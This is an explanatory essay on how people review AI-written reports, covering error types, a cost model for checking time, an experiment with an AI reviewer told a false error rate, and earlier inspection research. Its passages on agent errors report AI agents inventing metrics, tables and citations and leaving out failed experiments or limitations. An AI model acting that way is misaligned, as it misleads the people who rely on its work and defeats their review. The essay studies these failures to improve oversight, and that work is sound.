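# How people review AI-written documents at scale, and where review fails

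## What a reviewer of AI-written documents has to do

A *reviewer* checks a *work product*, which is any finished document that someone will use, before anyone relies on it. An AI-written work product might be a market report, a spreadsheet analysis, a slide deck, or the note that goes into a patient's record after an appointment. Editors, auditors and senior colleagues have always reviewed other people's drafts, and the number of drafts stayed manageable because people could write only so quickly. AI agents have removed that limit. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, searching the web, running code and editing files, and it can produce a long report with citations in minutes.

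Documents are already one of the main things people get from AI systems. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorts conversations with the company's Claude models by output and finds that documents and reports account for 15% of conversations in its chat and Cowork products, and for 20% of the conversations about work. In medicine, the usual tool is the AI scribe, which drafts the clinical note for the clinician to review after the appointment (Mass General Brigham, *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*). Akula (2026), in *Beyond AI Scribes*, cites a count of 1,744 US hospitals with such a tool by mid-2025, or nearly two-thirds of the hospitals that run the Epic records system.

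The most extreme numbers come from Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) explains that this estimate is based on the average amount of text per session and the time a person would take to read it. Checking the text would take additional time. However, Anthropic is not a typical office, because it has rebuilt its work around its own agents.

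### The errors in a ten-page report

Suppose a maker of home batteries is thinking of selling in Portugal, and a manager asks an AI agent for a market report. The agent returns ten pages containing 40 factual claims, 15 numbers (some copied from sources and some calculated), 20 references, and a recommendation to enter the market next year. Studies of real agents describe every kind of error in this imaginary case.

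The simplest error is a wrong figure. A report might say there are 41,000 home batteries when the energy regulator counted 14,000, or the agent might have computed a growth rate from the wrong column. Sometimes the agent has made the figure up. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), an evaluation of agents on 100 research tasks, lists failures that include metrics, tables and charts invented during the analysis, and claims that nobody can trace back to code the agent ran.

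References go wrong in two ways that look alike on the page. The report may cite a trade association survey that does not exist, or it may cite a real ministry paper for a claim about batteries when the paper only discusses solar panels. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), an audit of agents working on unsolved biomedical questions, measured both errors. About 35 of 4,863 citation identifiers, or 0.7%, were fabricated. Of 4,649 citations to real papers, 15.9% pointed to a paper that did not support the claim. At those rates, the battery report would have about three references that fail to support their sentences, and roughly one report in seven would contain an invented reference. Models differ a good deal, and GLM-5.1 fabricated about 15% of its identifiers, mostly clinical-trial numbers it supplied from memory. Misattributed sources also occur outside biomedicine. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations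 in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites tests in which the source supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% for Claude with search, both from an earlier generation of systems.

A report can also draw bad conclusions from correct facts. For example, an agent might correctly report that Portuguese installations doubled last year and conclude that they will double again, even though the rush came in the last months of a subsidy that has since ended. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that search the literature and write long cited reports, and sorts their errors by the stage of work where they arise. Besides failures in collecting sources, it describes analysis errors, such as swapping cause and effect or combining two separate facts into one misleading claim, and generalisation errors, in which the agent stretches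 a finding into a new field or drops the qualifier that made it true.

The last kind is the *omission*, where the document leaves out something important without saying anything false. The battery report never mentions a new fire rule that keeps batteries out of apartment blocks, where half the intended customers live. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* lists the same fault in research write-ups, where agents leave out failed experiments or limitations that invalidate the finding. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* covers a Yale School of Medicine study in which AI-drafted clinical notes often lacked important details, such as how long the patient had had the symptoms.

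There is some evidence on where these errors enter. Many research systems divide the work among several agents, and in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) checked each agent's output against its input. Almost all the agents made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document. In one system, AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final report started with the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. Roughly 31% of those were hallucinations, meaning content with no basis in the agent's input, and the rest were citation mistakes. If that pattern holds elsewhere, sentences that combine several sources deserve the most suspicion, and these often contain the recommendation.

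### Levels of review

The quickest review is a *read-through*, in which the reviewer reads the report without consulting anything else. Ten pages take 20 minutes at an ordinary pace and perhaps 40 with care. A careful reader will notice that the report gives 14,000 batteries on page 3 and 41,000 on page 7, or that the forecast ignores the end of the subsidy, if the report mentions it. To catch other errors, the reader has to rely on what they already know, and an invented survey with a plausible title and year looks just like a real one.

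In a *source check*, the reviewer compares each claim with the document, data or calculation it rests on. People often check only that the reference exists. That takes a few minutes and catches invented references, but on *OpenBioRQ*'s counts it would have caught about 35 bad citations and missed about 740 others. The reviewer also has to open the ministry paper, find the passage and decide whether it supports the sentence. At five minutes for each of the 40 claims and 15 figures, the battery report takes about four and a half hours to check.

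Five minutes may be more than enough or too little, depending on the subject. Huang and colleagues needed more than 400 expert-hours to build a set of 944 verified claims, or about 25 minutes a claim across as many as four rounds of checking, and they report that a single hard claim can take hours. Their experts had a harder job than most reviewers because they worked on important claims that an automatic checker had already marked as risky, and tested them against the wider literature as well as the cited paper. They checked the wider literature because a cited source can be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and some claims have no citation.

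Redoing the work is the most thorough check. The reviewer, or a second analyst, starts from the manager's original question, finds the data, draws a conclusion and only then compares it with the agent's. This check is the most likely to find the fire rule, because the second analyst looks for whatever matters to a battery seller rather than for what the agent wrote down. It also takes about as much work as having no agent. In *GDPval*, a set of realistic office tasks from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experienced professionals took an average of 404 minutes to do a task, while assessing a model's version took 109 minutes. The assessors had the request and the reference files and were ranking unlabelled work products against each other, so they did more than read the work through but probably didn't do a full source check.

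In practice, people redo parts of the work. They might recalculate the growth rate, or run their own search on the two facts that the recommendation depends on. Even this requires materials that agents do not always leave behind. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that carry out research on their own, reports that of 24 systems, 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. A *trace* is an agent's record of its plan, actions and sources.

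| Error in the battery report | Read-through | Source check | Redoing the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong figure | Only if it clashes with another number or with what the reviewer knows | Yes, if the reviewer also checks the calculation | Yes |
| Invented source | Rarely | Yes | Usually |
| Real source that does not support the claim | Rarely | Yes, if the reviewer reads the passage | Usually |
| Faulty inference | Sometimes | Sometimes | Usually |
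| Omission | Only if the reviewer knows what should be there | Only if an opened source happens to mention it | Often |
| Rough time | 20 to 40 minutes | 4 to 5 hours | A working day or more |

How far down this list a reviewer should go depends on how much work the checking takes and how much harm an uncaught error would do. Axios complains that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved.

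### Checking a draft that nobody on the team wrote

An analyst who had written the battery report herself would know where it was weak. She would remember that the installation count came from a badly scanned table and that she had guessed at one of the market shares, so she could tell a colleague which page to check first.

A reviewer of an agent's draft lacks that knowledge. AMWA Northern California's *The Verification Bottleneck*, an account of a 2026 conference session for medical writers, describes the change for clinical study reports, the long documents that set out a drug trial's results for regulators. A writer who drafts one by hand learns which outcomes mattered, where the trial protocol was ambiguous and why certain numbers look odd, but a writer who receives one from an AI tool has to work all of that out from scratch. Experienced reviewers have also learned to look hardest at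 hedged sentences, because human writers hedge when they are unsure, but language models can sound just as confident when they are wrong.

Linking each statement to its source helps a reviewer check the document, but the reviewer still has to decide whether the source is the right one and whether the conclusion follows from it. A full audit trail can take as long to review as the document itself.

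People who ask an AI for a report vary widely in how much they take part in producing it, so the requester is not always well prepared to review it. In Anthropic's logs, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds, while the median session that produced one in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, had a single human prompt. Someone who typed one prompt knows what they wanted but very little about how the agent produced the document.

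Outside experts can also struggle to review a report, because expertise is narrow. In a pilot round, Huang and colleagues asked annotators with doctoral-level training in one branch of language-model research to check reports on a neighbouring branch. They were slower and made more errors. Attention also faded over long sessions. Adding a second annotator helped less than the researchers had hoped, because second annotators who were slightly outside their field tended to defer to the first, which raised agreement without making the answers more correct. These are pilot observations, reported without error rates.

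### Measuring a review

Suppose the battery report contains ten errors. The reviewer flags nine passages, of which six are wrong and three are correct. The reviewer has caught six of the ten errors, a *detection rate* of 60%. The four errors still in the document are *escaped errors*, and the three correct passages that the reviewer flagged are *false alarms*. False alarms matter because somebody has to check each one. A reviewer who flagged every sentence would have a detection rate of 100% but would not help anyone locate the errors.

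In ordinary work, nobody knows how many errors a document contains, so nobody can say what share of them the reviewer found. Researchers get around this by adding known mistakes, called *planted errors*, to a document.

Even then, it helps to check what a study counted. In the *DeepFact* experiment, experts with PhD-level training checked reports on questions from their own specialities, and the researchers hid 143 claims with known answers among the rest. The experts judged 87 of the 143 (60.8%) correctly, a score that combines false claims caught with true claims passed. Because 120 of the claims were false, an expert who marked all 143 as unsupported would have scored 84%. The published totals show only that the experts caught between 53% and 73% of the false claims.

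Some errors escape review because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output and neglect evidence against it. An example is a manager who has heard of the fire rule but, after reading the confidently worded sales forecast, decides that the agent must have taken the rule into account. A manager who has never heard of the rule would also miss the omission, but out of ignorance rather than automation bias.

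### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can be used to calculate how much a sensible reviewer would check as errors become rarer, given assumptions about costs. Experiments with planted errors are the best way to find out whether real reviewers behave that way, because the researchers know the right answers. But the conditions in these experiments are artificial. Huang and colleagues told their experts that the batch contained hidden tests and made full payment depend on passing them. An employee with a report that is probably fine, and three more waiting, has less reason to check carefully.

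Usage logs cover far more people than any experiment. Anthropic can count how many conversations end in a report and how many prompts each report took. But a user who spent an afternoon checking a draft in another window before accepting it may leave much the same log as one who never read it.

Surveys and interviews can show what happened in that other window, and why, as long as people remember accurately and answer honestly. Comparing the two times from *GDPval* mixes measurement with recollection. Monitoring software recorded the 109 minutes of review, but the 404 minutes for doing the task are the professionals' own reports, which other experts then validated.

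Case reports are the most vivid evidence. Axios reports that a publication dismissed a reporter over quotations an AI had made up, and that the *New York Times* found false or misattributed quotes in a book about AI and truth. Invented references have also turned up in published reports. Such cases prove that errors get past review, and a good account can trace how. They cannot show how often this happens, because nobody counts the documents that were fine or the ones with errors still unnoticed.

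## A model of how much checking pays

Reviewing a draft takes time, but missed errors cause problems later. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) turns this trade-off into a formula for how long to check. The paper describes two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief, with figures from three companies' filings. The brief would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One analyst checks the draft against the filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and sends it on after six minutes. Compared with writing by hand, the first analyst saved 56 minutes and the second saved 84, but someone will have to deal with the two wrong figures in the second analyst's brief later.

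### The best checking time

The formula has four inputs. The share of drafts that contain an error is q, and the average time it takes to find an error when a draft has one is κ (the Greek letter kappa). A found error takes R minutes to repair, and an escaped one takes somebody c minutes to sort out later. Lijo's illustration sets κ at 5, R at 10 and c at 600, so an escaped error takes ten hours to sort out.

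The chance of finding an error within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

With κ at 5, a reviewer finds 63% of errors in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. Each further five minutes catches 63% of the remaining errors, so each finds fewer than the last. The curve comes from search theory, which Bernard Koopman and others developed to help the US Navy hunt submarines in the Second World War. It describes someone who searches steadily but never gets a better idea of where the target is.

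The expected cost of a draft, leaving out the time spent requesting it and waiting for it, is

V + q × (R × chance of finding the error + c × chance of missing it)

One more minute of checking adds a minute to this cost. It also brings some chance of catching the error, which saves c − R minutes. The expected saving is q × exp(−V/κ) × (c − R)/κ, and it falls as the check goes on. The reviewer should stop when it drops to one minute, which happens at

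V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The threshold q† ("q dagger") is the error rate below which even the first minute of checking saves less than a minute, so checking takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's illustration, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%, which is one faulty draft in 118.

### Why a better AI makes work faster but not cleaner

Putting different error rates into the formula gives the following results.

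| Share of drafts with an error | Best checking time | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | 5 |

The last column barely changes because a sensible reviewer stops when the chance that the draft still contains an unfound error has fallen to 0.85%. Reaching that point takes longer if the drafts start out worse. A company that replaces an AI that gets 10% of drafts wrong with one that gets 1% wrong therefore saves about 11.5 minutes of checking per draft, but its clients receive as many errors as before. Quality improves only once the AI's error rate falls below 0.85%. The reviewer then doesn't check at all, so the escape rate equals the AI's error rate.

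Quicker checking improves quality. If better source links halved κ to 2.5 minutes, the threshold and the number of escaped errors would also halve. With 10% of drafts faulty, the best checking time would fall from 12.3 minutes to 7.9. Lijo has not tested this prediction.

### The cost of over-trust

All of this assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. Suppose 10% of drafts are faulty but the reviewer believes it is 1%. The reviewer then spends 50 seconds on each draft instead of 12 minutes and repairs fewer errors, which together save about 12 minutes per draft. But errors escape in 8.5% of drafts instead of 0.85%. At 600 minutes each, the extra escaped errors add about 46 minutes per draft, for a net loss of 33.5 minutes.

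A reviewer who underestimates the error rate by a factor of m loses κ × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per draft, as long as the reviewer still checks something. Overestimating the rate tenfold wastes only 7 minutes, so a reviewer loses much less time by being too suspicious than by being too trusting.

People sometimes get faster and less accurate in this way. Lijo reanalyses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average and got the answer right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and an introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. GPT-4 therefore saved 11.5 minutes per task but increased wrong answers by 24.5 percentage points, so it saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to correct. The consultants may have trusted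 GPT-4 too much, or they may have checked little because not much depended on the answer, but the published data don't show which.

### One reviewer and a growing pile

In Lijo's model, the reviewer can always spend another five minutes on a draft, but a real reviewer's working day is limited. The following example is mine, not Lijo's. One reviewer has 480 minutes a day and divides them equally among the documents that arrive. As before, κ is 5 minutes and 10% of the drafts contain an error.

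| Documents per day | Minutes for each | Errors present | Detection rate | Escaped errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 20 | 2.4 | 98% | 0.04 |
| 96 | 5 | 9.6 | 63% | 3.5 |
| 480 | 1 | 48 | 18% | 39 |

When the number of documents rises twentyfold, the number of escaped errors rises about 900-fold, because there are more errors and the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. If each escaped error creates ten hours of work for other people, one day's review of 480 documents leaves them about 390 hours of work. Under Lijo's formula, the best checking time at this error rate is 12.3 minutes per document, so one reviewer can properly handle about 39 documents a day. At 480 documents, one more minute of checking would save nearly ten minutes of later work, which is a good reason to hire another reviewer or ask for fewer documents.

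*NOVA* (2026), a mathematical analysis of discovery by AI, describes the same bottleneck. When checking a candidate result takes far more work than generating it, the rate of discovery depends mainly on how many candidates can be checked.

The overloaded reviewer could also check 39 documents properly and approve the other 441 unread. On the exponential curve, this would catch 3.6 errors, while spending a minute on each document would catch 8.7, because the first minute of any check is the most productive. But if the reviewer needed five minutes to open the sources before finding anything, one-minute checks would catch nothing. The best plan would then be to spend about 11 minutes on each of 45 documents, which would catch about three errors. Whether to skim everything or check a few documents thoroughly therefore depends on how long the reviewer needs before they can start finding errors.

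### How review time limits the gain in speed

Review time also limits how much faster AI can make a task, however good its drafts are. If the task takes H minutes by hand, and someone using AI spends P minutes writing the request, L minutes waiting and V minutes checking, the speedup cannot exceed H/(P + L + V).

When OpenAI released *GDPval* in September 2025, the company said that leading models could do the tasks roughly a hundred times faster than experts. Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) pointed out that this counted only the time the model was running. In the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues put the ratio for GPT-5 at 90, since an expert took 404 minutes and the model about 4.5. Adding the 109 minutes that experts took to assess a draft reduces the speedup to at most 404/113.5, or about 3.6, which would require every draft to be usable.

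Graders preferred GPT-5's draft to the human expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert tries the model once and redoes every losing draft from scratch, the job goes 1.12 times as fast as it would by hand. If the expert keeps trying the model until a draft is good enough, it goes 1.39 times as fast. Lijo treats 1.12 as the low end of a range and 3.56 as the high end, because some of the losing drafts might need only a small fix. GPT-4o, the weakest of the four OpenAI models in the analysis, produced drafts 327 times faster than an expert could, but they won so rarely that trying one first made the job slower than doing it by hand.

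The 109 minutes in these estimates is grading time rather than ordinary review time. The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad draft, and it leaves out the time spent writing the request. It also leaves out the harm a catastrophic draft could do. Experts who rated GPT-5's losing drafts called about 3% of them catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon et al., 2026) provides a newer measurement on the same 220 public tasks. Experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 through a chat window took about 23% less time than experts working alone, a speedup of about 1.3. The time includes prompting, waiting, review and correction. The assisted experts' work also seems to have been better. An AI judge compared both groups' work with the outputs of another model, GLM 5.2, and found that GLM 5.2 matched or beat the assisted experts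 only about half as often as the unassisted ones. But different people worked in the two conditions, so some of the difference may come from the people.

The same paper estimates that GLM 5.2 working alone saves 1.64 hours (about 98 minutes) of expert time per task. This estimate excludes review time and counts savings only from drafts that matched or beat the expert's, which a user could not identify without checking the drafts. It is also less than the 109 minutes in *GDPval*, though the comparison is rough because the two averages use different weights.

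OpenAI reported no *GDPval* result for its more recent GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' October 2026 report on the model's benchmark scores. The benchmark is also narrow, covering 5% of US occupations according to *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026).

### Giving AI reviewers a false error rate

Lijo tested parts of the theory on AI reviewers, in 540 separate sessions. They checked briefs like the two analysts', each giving revenue, net income and operating margin for three companies. The figures came from filings made after the models' training data was collected, so the reviewers could not have memorised them. Each draft had no error or one planted error, such as a figure from an earlier period or a figure with two digits swapped.

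The AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered everything in the brief. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got through counted as 600. A full check therefore took 27 minutes, and on average it saved more time than it took whenever more than 4.5% of drafts were faulty.

In one part of the experiment, Lijo fixed the number of lookups. The reviewer caught 32% of the planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An exponential curve fitted these results somewhat better than a straight line, but only loosely, since it implies about 62% at three lookups rather than the observed 48%.

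Lijo then told the reviewer the true error rate and let it choose how much to check. It checked more as the rate rose, but in 96% of 120 reviews it made either no lookups or all nine. At a stated rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in just over half of them, and from 10% upwards it checked every line in all of them. By Lijo's formula, the number of lookups should rise gradually with the error rate. At 5%, a single lookup would have saved about four minutes per draft compared with making none or all nine.

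To test over-trust, Lijo told the reviewer that 3% of the drafts were faulty, when the true figure was 30%. The reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, though it had always looked something up when given the true rate. Wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none under the true rate. Using the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes of losses from escaped errors.

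A warning made little difference. When Lijo added an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, 26 of 40 reviews called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing. Errors still escaped in 17.5% of the briefs. In all three versions of the test, the reviewer corrected the wrong figure every time it looked up a line that showed it was wrong.

The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. It tested one model whose instructions gave the cost of every action, which few human reviewers know. It also didn't test the main prediction. The formula assumes that some chance of missing an error remains however long the reviewer searches, but in the experiment nine lookups caught every planted error. The sets of drafts with stated error rates of 2% and 5% contained only one faulty draft in total, so the results cannot show how well a reviewer finds rare errors,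 which people searching images often miss.

### How far the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that a draft contains at most one error that matters, but a long report often has several. If the errors are equally easy to find and the reviewer looks for all of them at once, the formula still works with q replaced by the expected number of errors. The value of κ is a bigger problem. Five minutes might suit a one-page brief, but the ten-page battery report takes more than four hours to source-check. If finding an error in that report takes two hours on average, the threshold rises from 0.85% to about 20%. With three errors expected, the formula gives a checking time of more than five hours. That is longer than the source check itself, because the exponential curve continues even after the reviewer has checked every claim.

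De Guenin, in *Optimum Distribution of Effort* (1961), called the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but saw definite drawbacks in other uses. In document review, spending more time does not expose some errors. Another 20 minutes of reading, for example, will not reveal that the battery report's survey was invented. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), which presents a similar model, allows checking to become harder as it goes deeper, because reviewers find the obvious errors first and later ones may require recalculation or a specialist.

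Lijo repeated the calculations with curves on which errors become easier or harder to find as the search goes on. The best checking time no longer followed the simple formula, and the number of escaped errors no longer stayed constant as the AI improved. The conclusion about over-trust held up better. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the over-trusting reviewer was faster and let more errors through. In the other, that reviewer was no slower and let through at least as many errors.

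Reviewers also rarely know the error rate, which varies widely between tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 of Lijo's briefs without a mistake. On multi-hour tasks in banking, law and consulting, the highest score listed in Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* is 75.5%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. Failing such a task is not the same as making one findable error, but the error rate on these tasks is clearly far above 0.85%. Showing that an AI's error rate is below 0.85% takes hundreds of fully checked drafts without an error.

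Reviewers cannot tell from an average, even an accurate one, which drafts to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026), a study of AI tools in regulated firms, found that reviewers had no basis for skipping any drafts when the tool did not indicate its confidence. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut the share that needed review to 49%, and errors stayed within the set tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool verify its own work as well cut the share to 44%, but this setup took 2.3 times as long and was the only one that exceeded the tolerance.

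The model assumes that the reviewer counts all the time lost to an escaped error, which is the assumption least likely to hold in an office. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* gives the worker and the institution separate payoffs for this reason. In Lijo's example, if the reviewer expects to bear only 60 of the 600 minutes, the threshold becomes 5/(60 − 10), or 10%. When 10% of drafts are faulty, that reviewer gains nothing by checking any of them, although the employer would want 12 minutes spent on each.

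## What inspection research found before generative AI

People were inspecting things for rare faults long before language models existed. Airport screeners search thousands of bags, radiologists read hundreds of mammograms for each cancer they find, and patent examiners review applications under time pressure. Researchers have measured how well such people perform when faults are rare, time is short and the work goes on for hours. Reviewers face the same conditions as the number of AI drafts grows, at least if the drafts also improve and faults become rarer. Most of the evidence concerns images and dials, so applying it to a ten-page report takes some judgement. Experiments with spreadsheets and journal manuscripts are closer to this kind of review.

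### Rare targets

People miss a larger share of the items they are searching for when those items are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people search cluttered displays somewhat like X-rayed luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

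Total misses fell even though the miss rate rose. Per 1,000 displays, they work out to 35 in the first condition and 3 in the second. Targets became 50 times rarer, but misses became only about 12 times rarer. In Lijo's model of checking time, the number of missed errors would not have fallen at all, so these searchers benefited much more from the drop in targets than the model's reviewer would from a similar drop in errors.

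To explain the effect, psychologists separate a person's ability to spot a target from their willingness to report one. Signal detection theory gives each a number. If H is the share of targets a person reports, and F is the share of target-free images they wrongly flag, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal curve, in standard deviations. The first number, d′ ("d prime"), measures sensitivity, which is how well the person can tell targets from everything else. The second, c, is the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. A person with a higher c raises fewer false alarms but misses more targets.

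*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion (how much evidence people needed before reporting a target) rose by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large shift. Sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) showed no reliable change. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The true shift may be smaller than this estimate, because effects tended to be larger in small studies than in large ones, a common sign of publication bias. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

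Fleck and Mitroff made an early challenge in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They suspected that people often saw the rare target but had already pressed the "nothing there" key out of habit. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among toys, clothes, birds and fruit across 1,400 displays, averaging less than three seconds on each. Half could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

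| Share of targets missed | Target in 50% of displays | Target in 10% | Target in 1–2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner | 7% | – | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |

When people could correct their responses, the effect of target rarity on misses was no longer statistically significant. But each group had only ten people, and misses still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare, so the study could easily have failed to detect a smaller effect. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*. People reviewing a document can nearly always turn back a page, so accidental key presses probably matter little there. They might matter more in a queue where reviewers approve each item with one click.

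In the most persuasive study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 old mammograms, half of them showing a cancer, to the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. The cases were spread out enough that cancers made up only about 1% of the radiologists' work, compared with 0.3% normally, and no radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Nine months after the last one was added, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single laboratory session of about three hours.

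The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory, where half the cases were cancers. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, and each of the other eight by at least one. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, but that difference could be due to chance.

The two settings differed in more than how rare cancer was. The laboratory readers knew they were in a study and had no patients to worry about. Putting the published averages into the formulas above gives a criterion that rises from about −0.28 to 0.16, as expected, but also a sensitivity that falls from about 1.8 to 1.4, which a change of criterion alone would not produce. That calculation is rough because it pools different radiologists, but the clinic itself may have made the task harder, perhaps through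 interruptions or haste. Evans and colleagues considered running both halves in the same setting and judged it impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if a tenth of their patients had cancer, and reading thousands of normal cases in a laboratory would take far too long.

Other medical studies found weaker evidence that rarity increases misses. In a laboratory study, Gur and colleagues (2003) found no significant effect of prevalence on radiologists' accuracy, although their later reanalysis found a change in confidence ratings consistent with a shift in the radiologists' decision criterion. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no increase in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

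The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players screen luggage for 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Mitroff, one of the researchers, concluded that searchers respond to how often each particular target appears. If readers behave like the players, someone used to finding weak citations may still miss a fake one, because invented references were much rarer in *OpenBioRQ*'s audit than real ones that did not support the claim.

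Laboratory figures may overstate the problem for document reviewers, who seldom learn what they missed. In Caruso and colleagues' analysis, the shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Most of this feedback confirmed that no target was present, which taught them how rare targets were. In one driving experiment, the effect appeared only with such feedback. Some classification tasks without feedback even produced the opposite result, with people broadening their idea of the target as real examples became scarce. A document reviewer who did the same might start flagging harmless wording. However, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback and still found that misses tripled.

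Visual search also differs from reading in a more basic way, because the target is visible. A searcher who looks in the right place and knows what to look for will see the gun, but a reviewer can read the battery report's invented survey without noticing that it is invented. The review task closest to visual search is probably checking the sources in a long reference list, where the reviewer makes one yes-or-no decision after another and most of the answers are yes.

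### Automation that usually works

Aviation researchers studied a different reason people miss rare faults, which they called complacency and which is close to automation bias. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues tested 24 adults on a simple flight simulator. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and was supposed to correct any that drifted. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults, and the software missed some of them. The participants knew this and had to catch each missed fault within ten seconds.

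For half the participants, the software's reliability stayed constant, with the software catching 14 of the 16 faults for some and 9 of the 16 for others. For the other half, it alternated between those two levels from one block to the next. People with the alternating software were soon catching more than 80% of the faults it missed, while people with the steady software continued to catch a low percentage. The gap was already significant in the second ten minutes.

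It made no significant difference whether the steady software left two faults per block or seven. The experiment therefore found an effect of predictability but not of rarity, though with only six people at each steady level, it could have missed a moderate effect of rarity. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments with 40 people. After about 20 minutes, people were again much worse at catching faults when the software was steady. But when watching the gauges was their only task, people caught the faults very efficiently whether or not the software was steady.

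That last result seems the most useful one for an office. It suggests that someone who checks an AI report between meetings and messages is more likely to miss errors than someone with a free hour, and that the risk may be greatest when the AI's drafts are of uniform quality. Both suggestions are only analogies. A gauge fault vanished after ten seconds, whereas a wrong figure stays on the page until someone checks it. The software also missed one fault in eight, so its errors were not rare.

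### Less time for each application

The best-known field evidence on hurried review comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Examiners there search older patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and non-obvious. The office allots them an average of about 19 hours per application, and promotion to a higher grade typically cuts an examiner's allowance by 10 to 15%.

Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, used promotions that reduced the time allowed for each review as a natural experiment. They used the patent office's application records to compare each examiner's decisions before and after the reduction. After a promotion, examiners searched less, made fewer rejections based on earlier inventions and granted more patents.

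Comparing each examiner's behaviour before and after promotion accounts for the possibility that lenient people get promoted. Experience is harder to rule out, because examiners always have more of it after a promotion. Frakes and Wasserman argue that experience accumulates gradually, whereas behaviour changed around the promotions.

Frakes and Wasserman concluded that the additional patents were of below-average quality, based partly on how the same inventions had fared at the European and Japanese offices. This makes it likelier that examiners with less time were approving applications carelessly than that examiners with more time were rejecting good ones. However, the study contains no count of mistakes, so it gives no detection rate.

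In some respects a patent examiner resembles a report reviewer more than a baggage screener does. The important fact is often missing from the document, so the examiner has to look for it elsewhere, as with the fire rule in the battery report. The examiner also needs a reason to reject an application, so it goes through if a short search finds nothing. A manager reviewing an AI report is in much the same position. But examiners have much more time, so the effect of cutting 19 hours by a tenth is weak evidence of what happens when a reviewer's time per report falls from 20 minutes to one.

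Giving people more time also doesn't guarantee they will use it well. Fleck and Mitroff describe an experiment by Wolfe's group in which searchers received "speeding tickets" for answering too fast. The searchers slowed down, but their miss rates stayed relatively high.

### Long sessions

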